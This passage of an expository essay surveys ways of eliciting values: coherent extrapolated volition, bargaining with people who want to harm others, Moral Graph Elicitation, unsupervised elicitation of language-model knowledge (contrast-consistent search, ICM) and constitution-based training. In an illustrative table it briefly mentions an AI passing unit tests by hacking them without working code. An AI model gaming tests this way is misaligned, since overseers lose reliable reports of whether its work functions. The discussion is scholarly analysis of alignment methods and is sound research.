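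Where people's volitions diverge, the system should leave options open and wait for them to decide. If humanity's wishes turn out to be too chaotic to extrapolate, it should stop visibly and safely. Such a system might prevent hospitals from allocating kidneys by race but leave the question of age to Ruth's committee.

Yudkowsky says in the paper that he revised the proposal within two days of writing it. He came to see the procedure as a first step, used mainly to find out which procedure humanity would prefer to it. He left rules about how much agreement is necessary as possible features of a later arrangement, because a rule that demands compromise is very hard to remove by compromise. But someone must still write the first version, and he admits that different first versions might lead to different final ones, each acceptable by its own standards. The outcome for humanity could then depend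 on the starting version, as with the two Helens, who read the same books in different orders.

### What Yudkowsky thought later

In Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky returns to the idea and treats it as unsuitable for the first superintelligence anyone builds. He argues that the first superintelligence should carry out a limited task that removes the immediate danger, and that coherent extrapolated volition is a goal people could agree on in advance for the second.

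An extrapolated standard might be easier to agree on because nobody knows yet what it would recommend. The article gives the analogy of two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron. Neither wants an AI system programmed with the other's figure or with one halfway between, but both could accept a system that works out the answer from evidence. The analogy is less reassuring for morality. The electron has a mass, so the scientist who turns out to be wrong will have learned something, whereas a person whose deepest commitments lose out in the extrapolation may only have been outnumbered.

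Yudkowsky's account of what "right" means leaves this difference in place. On his view, a person who asks what is right is asking what an idealised version of their present mind would want. A drug that made Fred enjoy murder therefore wouldn't make murder right in the sense Fred means today. But this view also makes the meaning depend on each person's own mind, and Yudkowsky thinks it unlikely that all humans are asking exactly the same question.

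He is not very worried that volitions will fail to cohere. If they conflict about pizza toppings, the system should leave toppings alone. If they seem to conflict about everything, even about whether to let a machine turn everyone into paperclips, then the programmers have probably chosen a silly definition of volition. This makes it hard to find out whether humanity's volitions cohere, because programmers who expect agreement could keep changing the definition until they found some. Arbital warns that after a dozen attempts, the definition that finally passed would probably be the first one whose remaining flaws were hidden.

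Incoherence within one person worries him even less. If someone prefers onions to pineapple on her pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions, we could ask her to choose from all three at once, see which she enjoys most, or only make sure that the pizza isn't poisonous. These suggestions work well for pizza but help less with the committee's cycle, because three people who choose from all three rules at once will choose three different rules.

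### Bargaining with people who want to do harm

One way to combine conflicting volitions is through bargaining. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested an imaginary parliament for a single person who is unsure which ethical theory is true. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to how plausible the person finds it, and delegates can use most of their influence on an issue that matters a great deal under their theory. Yudkowsky adapted the idea so that the delegates represent people. A small group that strongly opposes cruelty to animals could then protect animals from it, provided hardly anyone else gains much from the cruelty.

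The deal each delegate can negotiate depends on what would happen if they failed to agree. In Bostrom's version, they negotiate as if, without an agreement, the parliament would pick one delegate at random and do whatever that delegate wants. This gives even a large majority a reason to compromise. But as Thomas Cederborg pointed out, it also rewards people who sincerely want to hurt others.

Suppose there are 100 people. Ninety-nine want the same pleasant future, which we can score as 1 for each of them, while a future in which they get nothing scores 0. The hundredth person has other plans. Without a deal, the 99 have a 99% chance of the pleasant future and a 1% chance of whatever the hundredth person would do to them. They should accept any deal that is better than that gamble. If their score falls in proportion to the resources they give up, we can work out the most that the hundredth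 person could demand:

| What the hundredth person would do to the others | Their score if it happened | Their expected score without a deal | Largest share of resources they would give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 0 | 0.99 | 1% |
| Harm them | −10 | 0.89 | 11% |
| Harm them badly | −50 | 0.49 | 51% |
| Create a hell for them | −100 | −0.01 | all of them |

A merely selfish person gets 1% of the resources, which is an equal share. Someone who wants to create a hell 100 times as bad as the pleasant future is good can take everything, if he prefers that to a 1% chance of creating the hell. If the hell is 1,000 times as bad, the other 99 people's expected score without a deal is −9.01, so they should even agree to some torment to avoid the risk of more. A rule against empty threats wouldn't help, because he isn't bluffing.

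The problem hardly arises in Bostrom's original setting. The ethical theories that one person favours may disagree, but they seldom include one that calls for supporters of the others to suffer. But people who think that heretics deserve eternal torment have been common in many periods of history.

Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a note he added to the Arbital article in 2023, calling it more than enough reason not to start the bargaining from a random dictator. He also wrote that anyone who couldn't reliably spot such a problem, possibly including himself, wasn't reliable enough to implement the proposal, and that it was probably a bad idea for humans of ordinary intelligence to try.

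Dropping the random dictator isn't enough. Unrestricted majority rule would let 51% of people torment the other 49%, even if they only mildly wanted to. Allowing only changes that make nobody worse off would rule out almost everything, because among billions of people, almost any action makes somebody worse off.

A more promising repair is to filter preferences before the bargaining begins. A preference about Steve would count only if it came from concern for Steve's well-being, or if Steve would approve of counting it. Steve wouldn't approve of a wish to send him to hell, so nobody could use it to bargain with him.

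The filter seems right for this case, but someone still has to decide what counts as concern for Steve's well-being. A zealot may sincerely believe that suffering would purify Steve's soul. The filter might also remove many of the views that a committee needs to combine. Ruth wants the 20-year-old to get the kidney before the 80-year-old. Her wish that the 80-year-old should wait isn't concern for the 80-year-old, who may well not approve of counting it. If we discard all such wishes, we are left with everybody's hope that each patient will get a kidney, which doesn't help decide who gets the only one. Defenders of the filter accept that a group will no longer get whatever it wants, because the filter is meant to protect individuals from the group.

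### Interviews, cards and stories

Nobody can run Yudkowsky's extrapolation, but *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) tries out a procedure that takes the average participant about 15 minutes. The procedure, called Moral Graph Elicitation, is meant to produce guidance for training a chatbot.

They define values as the things people pay attention to when choosing, if those things matter for their own sake. Someone who picks a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend might check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate talk. Only the second reflects a value. The procedure has four steps:

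1. *Interview.* Participants pick one of three questions that a user might ask a chatbot. A Christian girl asks whether to have an abortion, a parent asks how to handle a 10-year-old who won't do his homework, and someone asks what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 used. Participants say what the chatbot should consider. GPT-4, a language model, then asks what they have paid attention to in similar choices of their own, or what someone they admire would notice.
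2. *Value card.* GPT-4 turns the answers into a card with a title and a short list of things to attend to. The "Igniting Curiosity" card, for example, lists signs of genuine curiosity and opportunities to guide people towards their passions. Participants can ask for changes, and the system merges cards that express the same value.
3. *Judgements of wisdom.* GPT-4 writes stories about imaginary people who used to choose by one card and now choose by another. Each participant reads three and says whether the person in the story became wiser.
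4. *Graph.* If most participants say yes, the graph gets an arrow from the first card to the second, labelled with the kind of situation it applies to.

Klingefjord and colleagues count a new value as wiser if a person who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the old one, because the new value clarifies what mattered about the old one or balances it against something else. For instance, participants agreed that a parent who moves from inspiring discipline to igniting curiosity has become wiser about motivating a child, since both aim at a sense of achievement, which igniting curiosity produces more effectively.

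To find the best card for a situation, the team uses PageRank, the method Google developed to rank web pages. A card scores highly if arrows lead to it from other high-scoring cards. Suppose three cards each have an arrow to card A, A has an arrow to card D, and two other cards have arrows to card E. With the usual settings, every card starts with 0.15 points and passes on 85% of its total. A then scores 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.45 = 0.53, E scores 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.30 = 0.41, and D scores 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.53 = 0.60. D ranks first with one arrow, although A has three. This makes sense if "wiser than" is transitive, so that whatever improves on A also improves on the three cards below it. The team found some support for this over one step, and says it needs more research.

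### What 500 Americans produced

The team recruited 500 people who matched the US population in age, sex and political affiliation, and 97% of them ended up with a value card. The final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle. About 89% felt well represented. After seeing one card that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, 89% thought their value had a fair place in the graph.

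Two comparison groups of 300 people instead submitted short statements and voted on them, a method the AI company Anthropic had used to collect principles for a chatbot. These groups gave lower ratings on every relevant question. But people who have just had a private conversation about what matters to them may feel well represented regardless of what happens to their answers afterwards. Klingefjord and colleagues also treat thinking that a card has a fair place as an endorsement, though this is weaker than agreeing that the card above it is wiser.

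They also looked for signs that the procedure brings out expertise. Among participants who said they had had or considered an abortion, the most common value was "Informed Autonomy", which came up in 22% of 60 interviews (about 13). As the team added more participants' judgements, its card rose towards the top by PageRank but slipped slightly in a simple count of votes. The rise is encouraging because nobody had told the other participants whose card it was. But the result concerns one card and one question, and the team itself decided that these women were the experts, much as Hume had to decide who the good critics were.

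Participants were about as likely to approve a card written for a different question (38.3%) as one written for the question they had picked (38.2%). The team concludes that the cards generalise to new situations, but the result could also mean that the cards are so broad that people can't tell which question they were written for.

One interview shows how the procedure deals with conflict. When asked about the Christian girl, the participant first answered that abortion would be murder. After several questions, GPT-4 offered her a card called "Religious Adherence", under which a chatbot should help users follow their religious beliefs. She accepted it for Christians only, because helping a Muslim or a Buddhist follow their faith would violate her own. GPT-4 assured her that the card wouldn't guide conversations with all users. She objected again, then agreed, "but only with fellow Christians",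 a restriction the card doesn't include. In the graph, the card belongs to a branch whose winner, "Faith-anchored personal growth", focuses on the user's own relationship with their faith and their personal conscience.

Klingefjord and colleagues see this as progress from an ideological slogan to the value behind it. That may be true of her opening remark, but she said twice that other religions are false, which seems to be a belief rather than a slogan. The card leaves it out because a card lists what to pay attention to, and people can pay attention to the same things and still reach opposite verdicts. Ruth and Tom could both sign a card listing "how much of life each patient has already had", even though Tom thinks it shouldn't affect who gets the kidney. Some of the agreement in the graph may therefore come from the card format.

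The team acknowledges other limits. The sample was American, and the method might do worse in Nigeria, China or the United Arab Emirates. Some conflicts are about power, so finding a wiser value won't resolve them. A value that suits a human adviser may not suit a chatbot. The team also had not yet trained a model on the graph to see whether people liked the result.

### From cards to institutions

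*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025), co-written by all three inventors of the moral graph, places the cards in a larger programme. It argues that AI systems and institutions need *thick models of value*, which represent why people care about something as well as what they choose. Lists of what people attend to are one example. If a social media company records only clicks, it will turn a user's wish for connection into a count of daily users, and investors will turn that into quarterly revenue, losing sight of the original wish.

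They argue that to exclude choices that result from addiction or ignorance, somebody has to decide what counts as full information or a distorting condition, and a list of preferences doesn't contain the answer. Carlsmith would recognise this point about idealised preferences. The weakness of written principles is that people can read vague words in many ways. A thick model would limit what can count as a value, much as grammar limits what can count as a sentence, without saying which values anyone should hold.

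The limits probably cannot be so neutral. The programme aims to separate values such as love and responsibility from tastes, fads and addictions, and a devoted collector of vintage trainers might object to having his interest classed as a fad. Edelman and colleagues could reply that every method of elicitation relies on some view of what is worth asking about, and that it is better to state that view openly. That seems right, but a view stated openly can still be mistaken. They describe thick models as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

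### Do the votes find a standard or make one?

Klingefjord and colleagues count a value as wiser than an old one if someone who has learned to live by it no longer needs the old one. This definition doesn't mention any independent moral truth. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they think that people can recognise a step as an improvement without knowing where all the steps lead. Votes can still be mistaken by this definition, because participants who vote on a story about an imaginary parent may never have lived by either value and so are predicting what they would find. Researchers could ask parents to try the curiosity card for a few months, and conclude that the vote was wrong if many said they missed discipline.

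If few did, the vote would have reflected something about those parents, though not necessarily what is best for their children. Both Helens would say their reading had made them wiser, yet they disagree about who should get her kidney.

The stories make it harder to tell what the votes measure. GPT-4 writes each one to make the change look like a gain in wisdom. It could presumably write an equally good story about a parent who starts with curiosity and learns that children give up on what fascinates them unless they also develop some discipline. A fair test would show each story to a different group. If most people in both groups said the parent had become wiser, their votes would depend on which story they had read. The near absence of cycles doesn't rule this out, because two cards can form a cycle only if participants judge stories in both directions.

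It would also help to repeat the procedure with a different language model and new participants. If the two graphs largely matched, that would be evidence that the participants shared a standard before the interviews. But that standard could be a shared prejudice, and language models trained on similar text might steer people the same way. If the graphs differed and each group was content with its own, the procedure would have helped to create the standard.

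A standard that people make together can still be worth having, as most laws are. But its authority comes from their consent, so they need to know what they are agreeing to. The participant who would help only fellow Christians thought she was describing a rule for people like herself, because GPT-4's output described it that way, but her card went into a graph meant for everyone.

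## Eliciting moral judgements from language models by coherence

The moral graph used a language model to interview people. Other researchers question only the model. A language model learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of human writing, much of it about who behaved badly and why. To predict this writing well, the model may have had to form something like the writers' shared concept of wrongness. If so, a set of answers that fit together might reveal that concept, even if no person supplies any of them.

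Asking a *pretrained* model a question may not elicit the concept. Such a model has learned only from predicting text, so it continues whatever it receives, and the most likely continuation may be a common mistake. Companies turn these models into chatbots by training them further on answers that people wrote or preferred. *Unsupervised elicitation* tries to use coherence in place of those human answers.

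### Looking for yes and no inside a model

An early method, contrast-consistent search, uses a model's internal states instead of its output. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) began with yes-or-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?". They wrote out each question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and recorded the list of numbers the model computed for each version. They subtracted the average "yes" list from every "yes" list, and did the same for "no", so that the method wouldn't just detect which word came last. They then fitted a *probe*, a simple formula that turns a list into a probability that the answer is correct.

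They chose the probe with the lowest average loss over all the questions, where the loss for one question is

[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a claim and its denial. A probe that outputs 0.5 for everything would also meet this condition, so the second term penalises indecisive outputs. If a probe gives 0.9 for "yes" and 0.2 for "no", its loss is 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05. If it gives 0.5 for both, its loss is 0.25.

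On ten sets of questions, the probes trained without the correct answers were right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers. Probes trained on the correct answers reached 83.7%.

However, the loss doesn't determine which answer means "yes". A probe that gives 0.2 for "yes" and 0.9 for "no" also has a loss of 0.05, but it answers every question the opposite way. Burns and colleagues compared both readings with the correct answers and kept the better one, which requires knowing the correct answers. They suggest that claims joined by "and" could, in principle, show which reading is right. "Cats are mammals and trout are mammals" is false because trout are not mammals. If we swap "true" and "false" throughout, the joint claim becomes true while "cats are mammals" becomes false, but a claim joined by "and" can be true only if both halves are true.

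Although this trick can tell truth from falsehood, it can't tell a morality from its reverse, because someone who thinks lying is right and honesty is wrong uses "and" the same way we do.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that reversed answers are not the only wrong answers that achieve the best possible loss. A probe can use any feature that only some questions have, such as an even number of words, and give 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no" when a question has the feature, and the reverse when it doesn't. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller is always 0, so the loss is zero. With 20 questions, more than a million patterns of answers achieve zero loss, and only one of them is entirely correct.

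The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that anyone would find them in practice, so the team tested this. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews, then searched for a probe that would tell good reviews from bad. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance, and many of the probes could tell "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. In a more realistic version, the text mentioned what a character called Alice thought of the film, and the probes tracked Alice's opinion, though the team admits they may only have detected whether two words in the text matched. In a third version, Alice answered wrongly about companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the probes matched her wrong answers about companies and gave correct answers about everything else.

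Farquhar and colleagues expect later methods to have similar problems. To predict internet text, a model needs to represent what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and these representations can pass the same consistency tests as knowledge. The worry is more serious for morality than for film reviews, because a model that can continue an essay by a Catholic, a Kantian or a utilitarian must represent how each would answer moral questions, and all three sets of answers may be consistent.

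### Labels that predict one another

Internal Coherence Maximization, or ICM, adds a stronger requirement. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, look for a set of true-or-false labels in which the model can predict each label from all the others. They show the model every labelled claim but one, read off the probability it gives to the missing label, and repeat this for each claim. The score for a set of labels is

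U = α × P − I

where P is the sum of the logarithms of those probabilities, I counts the contradictions among the labels, and α is a weight, initially 50.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code. (Unit tests check automatically that a program works, and hacking them means passing without a working program.)
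4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

There are 16 ways to label the claims. The first two can't both be true, and neither can the last two. The example requires each pair to have opposite labels, which leaves four ways. It doesn't come with numbers, so the probabilities in this table are invented:

| Labels for claims 1 to 4 | Probability of each label, given the other three | α × P | I | U |
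|---|---|---|---|---|
| false, true, false, true | 0.90 | −21.1 | 0 | −21.1 |
| true, false, true, false | 0.60 | −102.2 | 0 | −102.2 |
| false, true, true, false | 0.30 | −240.8 | 0 | −240.8 |
| true, true, true, true | 0.95 | −10.3 | 4 | −14.3 |

The first row is ordinary morality and the second is its reverse. The third approves of both honesty and cheating on tests. The fourth consistent set disapproves of both and could score about the same as the third. The last row contains two contradictions, and I is 4 because the formula counts each contradictory pair in both orders.

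With these numbers, the self-contradictory row wins. If every label so far is "true", the next one is easy to predict, and the penalty for contradiction is too small to make up for it. Wen and colleagues also found that maximising the score left many contradictions in place, so their search repairs contradictions directly. It works as follows:

1. Pick a few claims, usually eight, and label them at random.
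2. Pick another claim, or return to an earlier one, and give it the label that the model finds most probable in the light of the rest.
3. If the new label contradicts another, try every consistent way of labelling the pair and choose the one with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if U rises. If U falls by d, keep the change with probability e^(−d/T), where T starts at 10 and shrinks as the search goes on.

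Accepting some bad changes early helps the search escape a poor start. A change that lowers U by 5 has a 61% chance of being accepted at the first step and about a 6% chance at the hundredth.

ICM did well on tasks where researchers could check the results. Models trained on its labels judged solutions to school maths problems correctly 77.0% of the time, compared with 78.1% for models trained on the correct labels. On questions that invite popular misconceptions, the figures were 90.9% and 92.0%. In choosing the more helpful and harmless of two chatbot replies, models trained on ICM's labels scored 68.0%, compared with 65.5% for models trained on ordinary human labels.

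Some of this success has simpler causes. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues gave models a few examples with *random* labels, which can show a model what kind of task it faces but not how to do it. That alone closed 53 to 93% of the performance gap between giving no examples and giving many correct ones. Feeding a model's own answers back to it as examples, with contradictions removed, closed 83 to 100%. They also note that the consistency check for the questions about misconceptions used the correct answers, some of which may have leaked into the result. When they ran the published ICM program on pairs of chatbot replies, its labels reached about 75% accuracy and then collapsed to about 46% before it had finished 256 items, and someone without the correct answers wouldn't have known when to stop it.

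### Why ordinary morality beats its reverse

The first two rows of the table are equally consistent, as are a ranking and its reverse. The first row scores higher only because the model gives its labels higher probabilities, which it does because most of the people who wrote its training text thought honesty was better than lying. If the model had been trained on text by people who admired liars, the same formula would score the second row higher.

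*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) makes a similar point more generally. It defines coherence as the joint likelihood of a model's behaviours and treats the pretrained model as the prior, the source of the elicitor's initial expectations. The search for coherence is unsupervised, but the whole process, including the original training, is "semi-supervised", so the method uses human answers that the model learned during that training.

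The gap between the first two rows may also be smaller than my invented numbers suggest.

Language models pick up patterns from examples, so after 150 examples that treat lying as harmless, a capable model may predict the 151st almost perfectly. The reversed labels would then score nearly as well as the usual ones. The main protection against this would come early in the search, when there are few labels and the model's predictions depend most on its training. When Wen and colleagues began a search with entirely wrong labels, accuracy fell only moderately. That is reassuring, but the test used factual questions, where a model's training may favour particular answers more strongly than it does on many moral questions.

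ICM also can't find a standard that few people have written about. Wen and colleagues imagined someone who loves poems about the sun. They paired poems so that only one mentioned the sun, counted that one as better, and asked the model to judge which was better. As they expected, ICM did no better than guessing. It might find a widely shared idea of a good poem, but an elicitor would still have to ask a particular reader what she values.

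### Testing the method on moral questions

Most of the moral tests so far use judgements from crowds of online workers. The largest collection, the Commonsense Norm Bank, contains 1.7 million judgements about everyday situations. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) assembled it in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* and trained a model called Delphi on it. Delphi classified killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. It matched the crowd on 92.8% of new cases, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, a general-purpose model of the time. Jiang and colleagues concluded that models need explicit moral teaching.

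Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, asked whether the teaching is necessary. They ran ICM on four pretrained models with 7 to 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), using 2,024 items from Norm Bank. For every model, ICM's labels agreed with the crowd's at least 81% of the time. They agreed more often than labels from the chatbot versions of the same models, and at least as often as labels from models trained on human labels.

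They also used ETHICS, a collection of short scenarios sorted by moral theory. The gains were largest for everyday cases, such as feeding a neighbour's dog expired meat. One small model rose from 65% to 86% on these cases, and another from 67% to 96%. The same two models rose only from 52% to 60% and from 49% to 60% on the utilitarian cases.

Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the weak utilitarian results to the difficulty of weighing consequences for different people, but their own example suggests a more mundane explanation. The task is to say which of two afternoons spent playing hide and seek with a younger brother is more pleasant. In one, the boy giggles whenever he is caught, and in the other he gets tired enough to nap without whining. The comparison involves hardly any moral theory, and many tired parents would prefer the afternoon with the nap.

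The third test looked for bias. It combined 38 rights with 213 social groups to make 8,094 statements, such as that women have the right to equal pay, and counted how often a model failed to affirm one. The average failure rate was 11.97% for pretrained models, 9.85% for chat models and 4.1% for ICM. But the right answer seems to be "true" for every statement, so a program that labelled everything "true" would have a perfect record. ICM's score already favours uniform labels, and because these statements don't contradict one another, a consistency check wouldn't stop ICM from giving them all the same label. Some of the failures may not reflect prejudice. A model could label "poor people have the right to own property" false because some governments don't respect that right. All the models failed less often when the statements said that people *should* have the right.

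### Agreement with whom?

"Accuracy" in these tests means agreement with people's labels. ETHICS excludes ambiguous items, for example by requiring four out of five raters to agree. If 90% of people would give the same verdict on a case, five random raters will reach the required agreement about 92% of the time. If people are evenly divided, five raters will still reach it 37.5% of the time by chance. The filter therefore removes most of the evenly divided cases but gives the rest a label that depends on which raters happened to be chosen.

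The study therefore tests whether ICM can recover an existing consensus, and it gives fairly good evidence that it can. This is useful to someone who needs 10,000 uncontroversial verdicts and can't pay for them. But the models may have had an advantage, because collections like these are public and could be in their training text. The study also didn't include Shrivastava and colleagues' comparison with randomly labelled examples, so we don't know how much of the gain came from showing the models what the task was.

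A high score is much harder to interpret for a question like the kidney cases, where the crowd splits. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar reviewed 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models. Fifty-two scored the models' verdicts against a reference answer, while only ten assessed whether a verdict was within the range that reasonable people might accept. Snoswell and colleagues object to scoring against a reference answer because there is often no single correct answer when reasonable people disagree.

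A more informative test would run ICM many times on the hard pairs of patients. If every run gave the same labels, the model would contain a definite view, though perhaps only the view of the majority. If different runs found different sets of labels with almost equal scores, the elicitor should report all of them, as with several equally good equilibria.

### Confident about the wrong thing

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether elicitation methods are less confident about open questions. They mixed maths solutions with political claims about what ought to be done. Ideally, a method would give extreme scores to the maths, where the answers are clear, and middling scores to the politics. They measured the share of the variation in scores that came from the maths, which would be about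 half if a method were equally confident about both. No unsupervised method reached 60%.

The team used a faster substitute for ICM that reuses a model's answers as examples and produces labels of similar accuracy. They also concede that mixing school maths with politics is artificial. Even so, the result is evidence against using a model's confidence to tell which moral questions are determinate.

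Canavan and colleagues also found that the methods tend to pick out the most prominent feature, even when the question is about something else. When the prompt asked whether public statements rated by fact-checkers were accurate, nearly all the methods sorted the statements better by political leaning than by accuracy. In another test, adding a remark that a character agreed with one of two maths solutions lowered most methods' accuracy by more than ten percentage points. Adding extra punctuation instead usually lowered it by less than five.

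Many features of a moral question could distract a model from the judgement it was asked to make. Asked whether an allocation rule is fair, it might instead label whether the rule sounds left-wing or whether the author seems kind. Those labels could still be coherent, so without an answer key the error would go unnoticed. Checking a sample by hand is sensible, but it works only for cases on which people already trust their own judgement.

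### Is training on a constitution a kind of reflective equilibrium?

Some developers write a set of principles for a model, called a *constitution*, and have the model criticise and revise its own answers to fit them. Wen and colleagues propose combining this with ICM, which would label which reply follows the constitution more closely. These labels would then guide further training. Because this combines principles with particular verdicts, it could be seen as wide reflective equilibrium carried out by a machine. In *Justice After Identity*, Neuman (2026) suggests that language models could support a computational version of the method, because they can compare principles, produce counterexamples and point out inconsistent judgements.

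The comparison with reflective equilibrium is partly right. The constitution supplies the principles, and the model's first answers, shaped by a great deal of human writing, can serve as initial judgements. Training then changes the judgements that conflict with the principles. The model's training data probably also includes many of the background theories that a wide equilibrium should include, more than one person could read in a lifetime.

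The constitution stays fixed during training, so a verdict that conflicts with it is always revised, however many people share that verdict. Suppose the constitution contains Ruth's early principle that unchosen traits shouldn't count unless they affect whether the transplant will work. A pretrained model might favour the 20-year-old over the 80-year-old, as Ruth did. Training would push the model to treat the two alike, whereas Ruth changed the principle.

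Developers can supply the missing half by rewriting the constitution when they can't accept one of the model's answers, then training again. But the judgements that prompt the revision are then the developers' own. This counts as reflective equilibrium only if they sometimes revise those judgements to fit the constitution too. A company that only edits the constitution until the answers suit it is describing its preferences without testing them.

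Two other steps are weak. The procedure doesn't require the model to bring in a relevant theory, such as Daniels's argument that everyone ages, and ICM only labels the claims on its list. The final agreement is also poor evidence that the principles are right, because the model is trained to reach it. Training would also produce agreement with a bad constitution, though perhaps with more difficulty. Verdicts trained to fit a constitution also can't provide the independent support that Daniels asks for.

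A better use of the model would be to label the same cases twice before any training, once with the constitution and once without. Ruth's committee should then discuss the cases where the labels differ. The model could also give the best argument for each side, varying which comes first, since the order may affect which side the committee takes.

Neuman warns that models can write polished statements that seem to reconcile people who still disagree, partly because companies train them to be inoffensive and to recommend compromise. If half the committee sides with Ruth about age and half with Tom, everyone might approve a sentence about "balancing fairness with medical benefit" without settling whether the 20-year-old or the 80-year-old gets the kidney.
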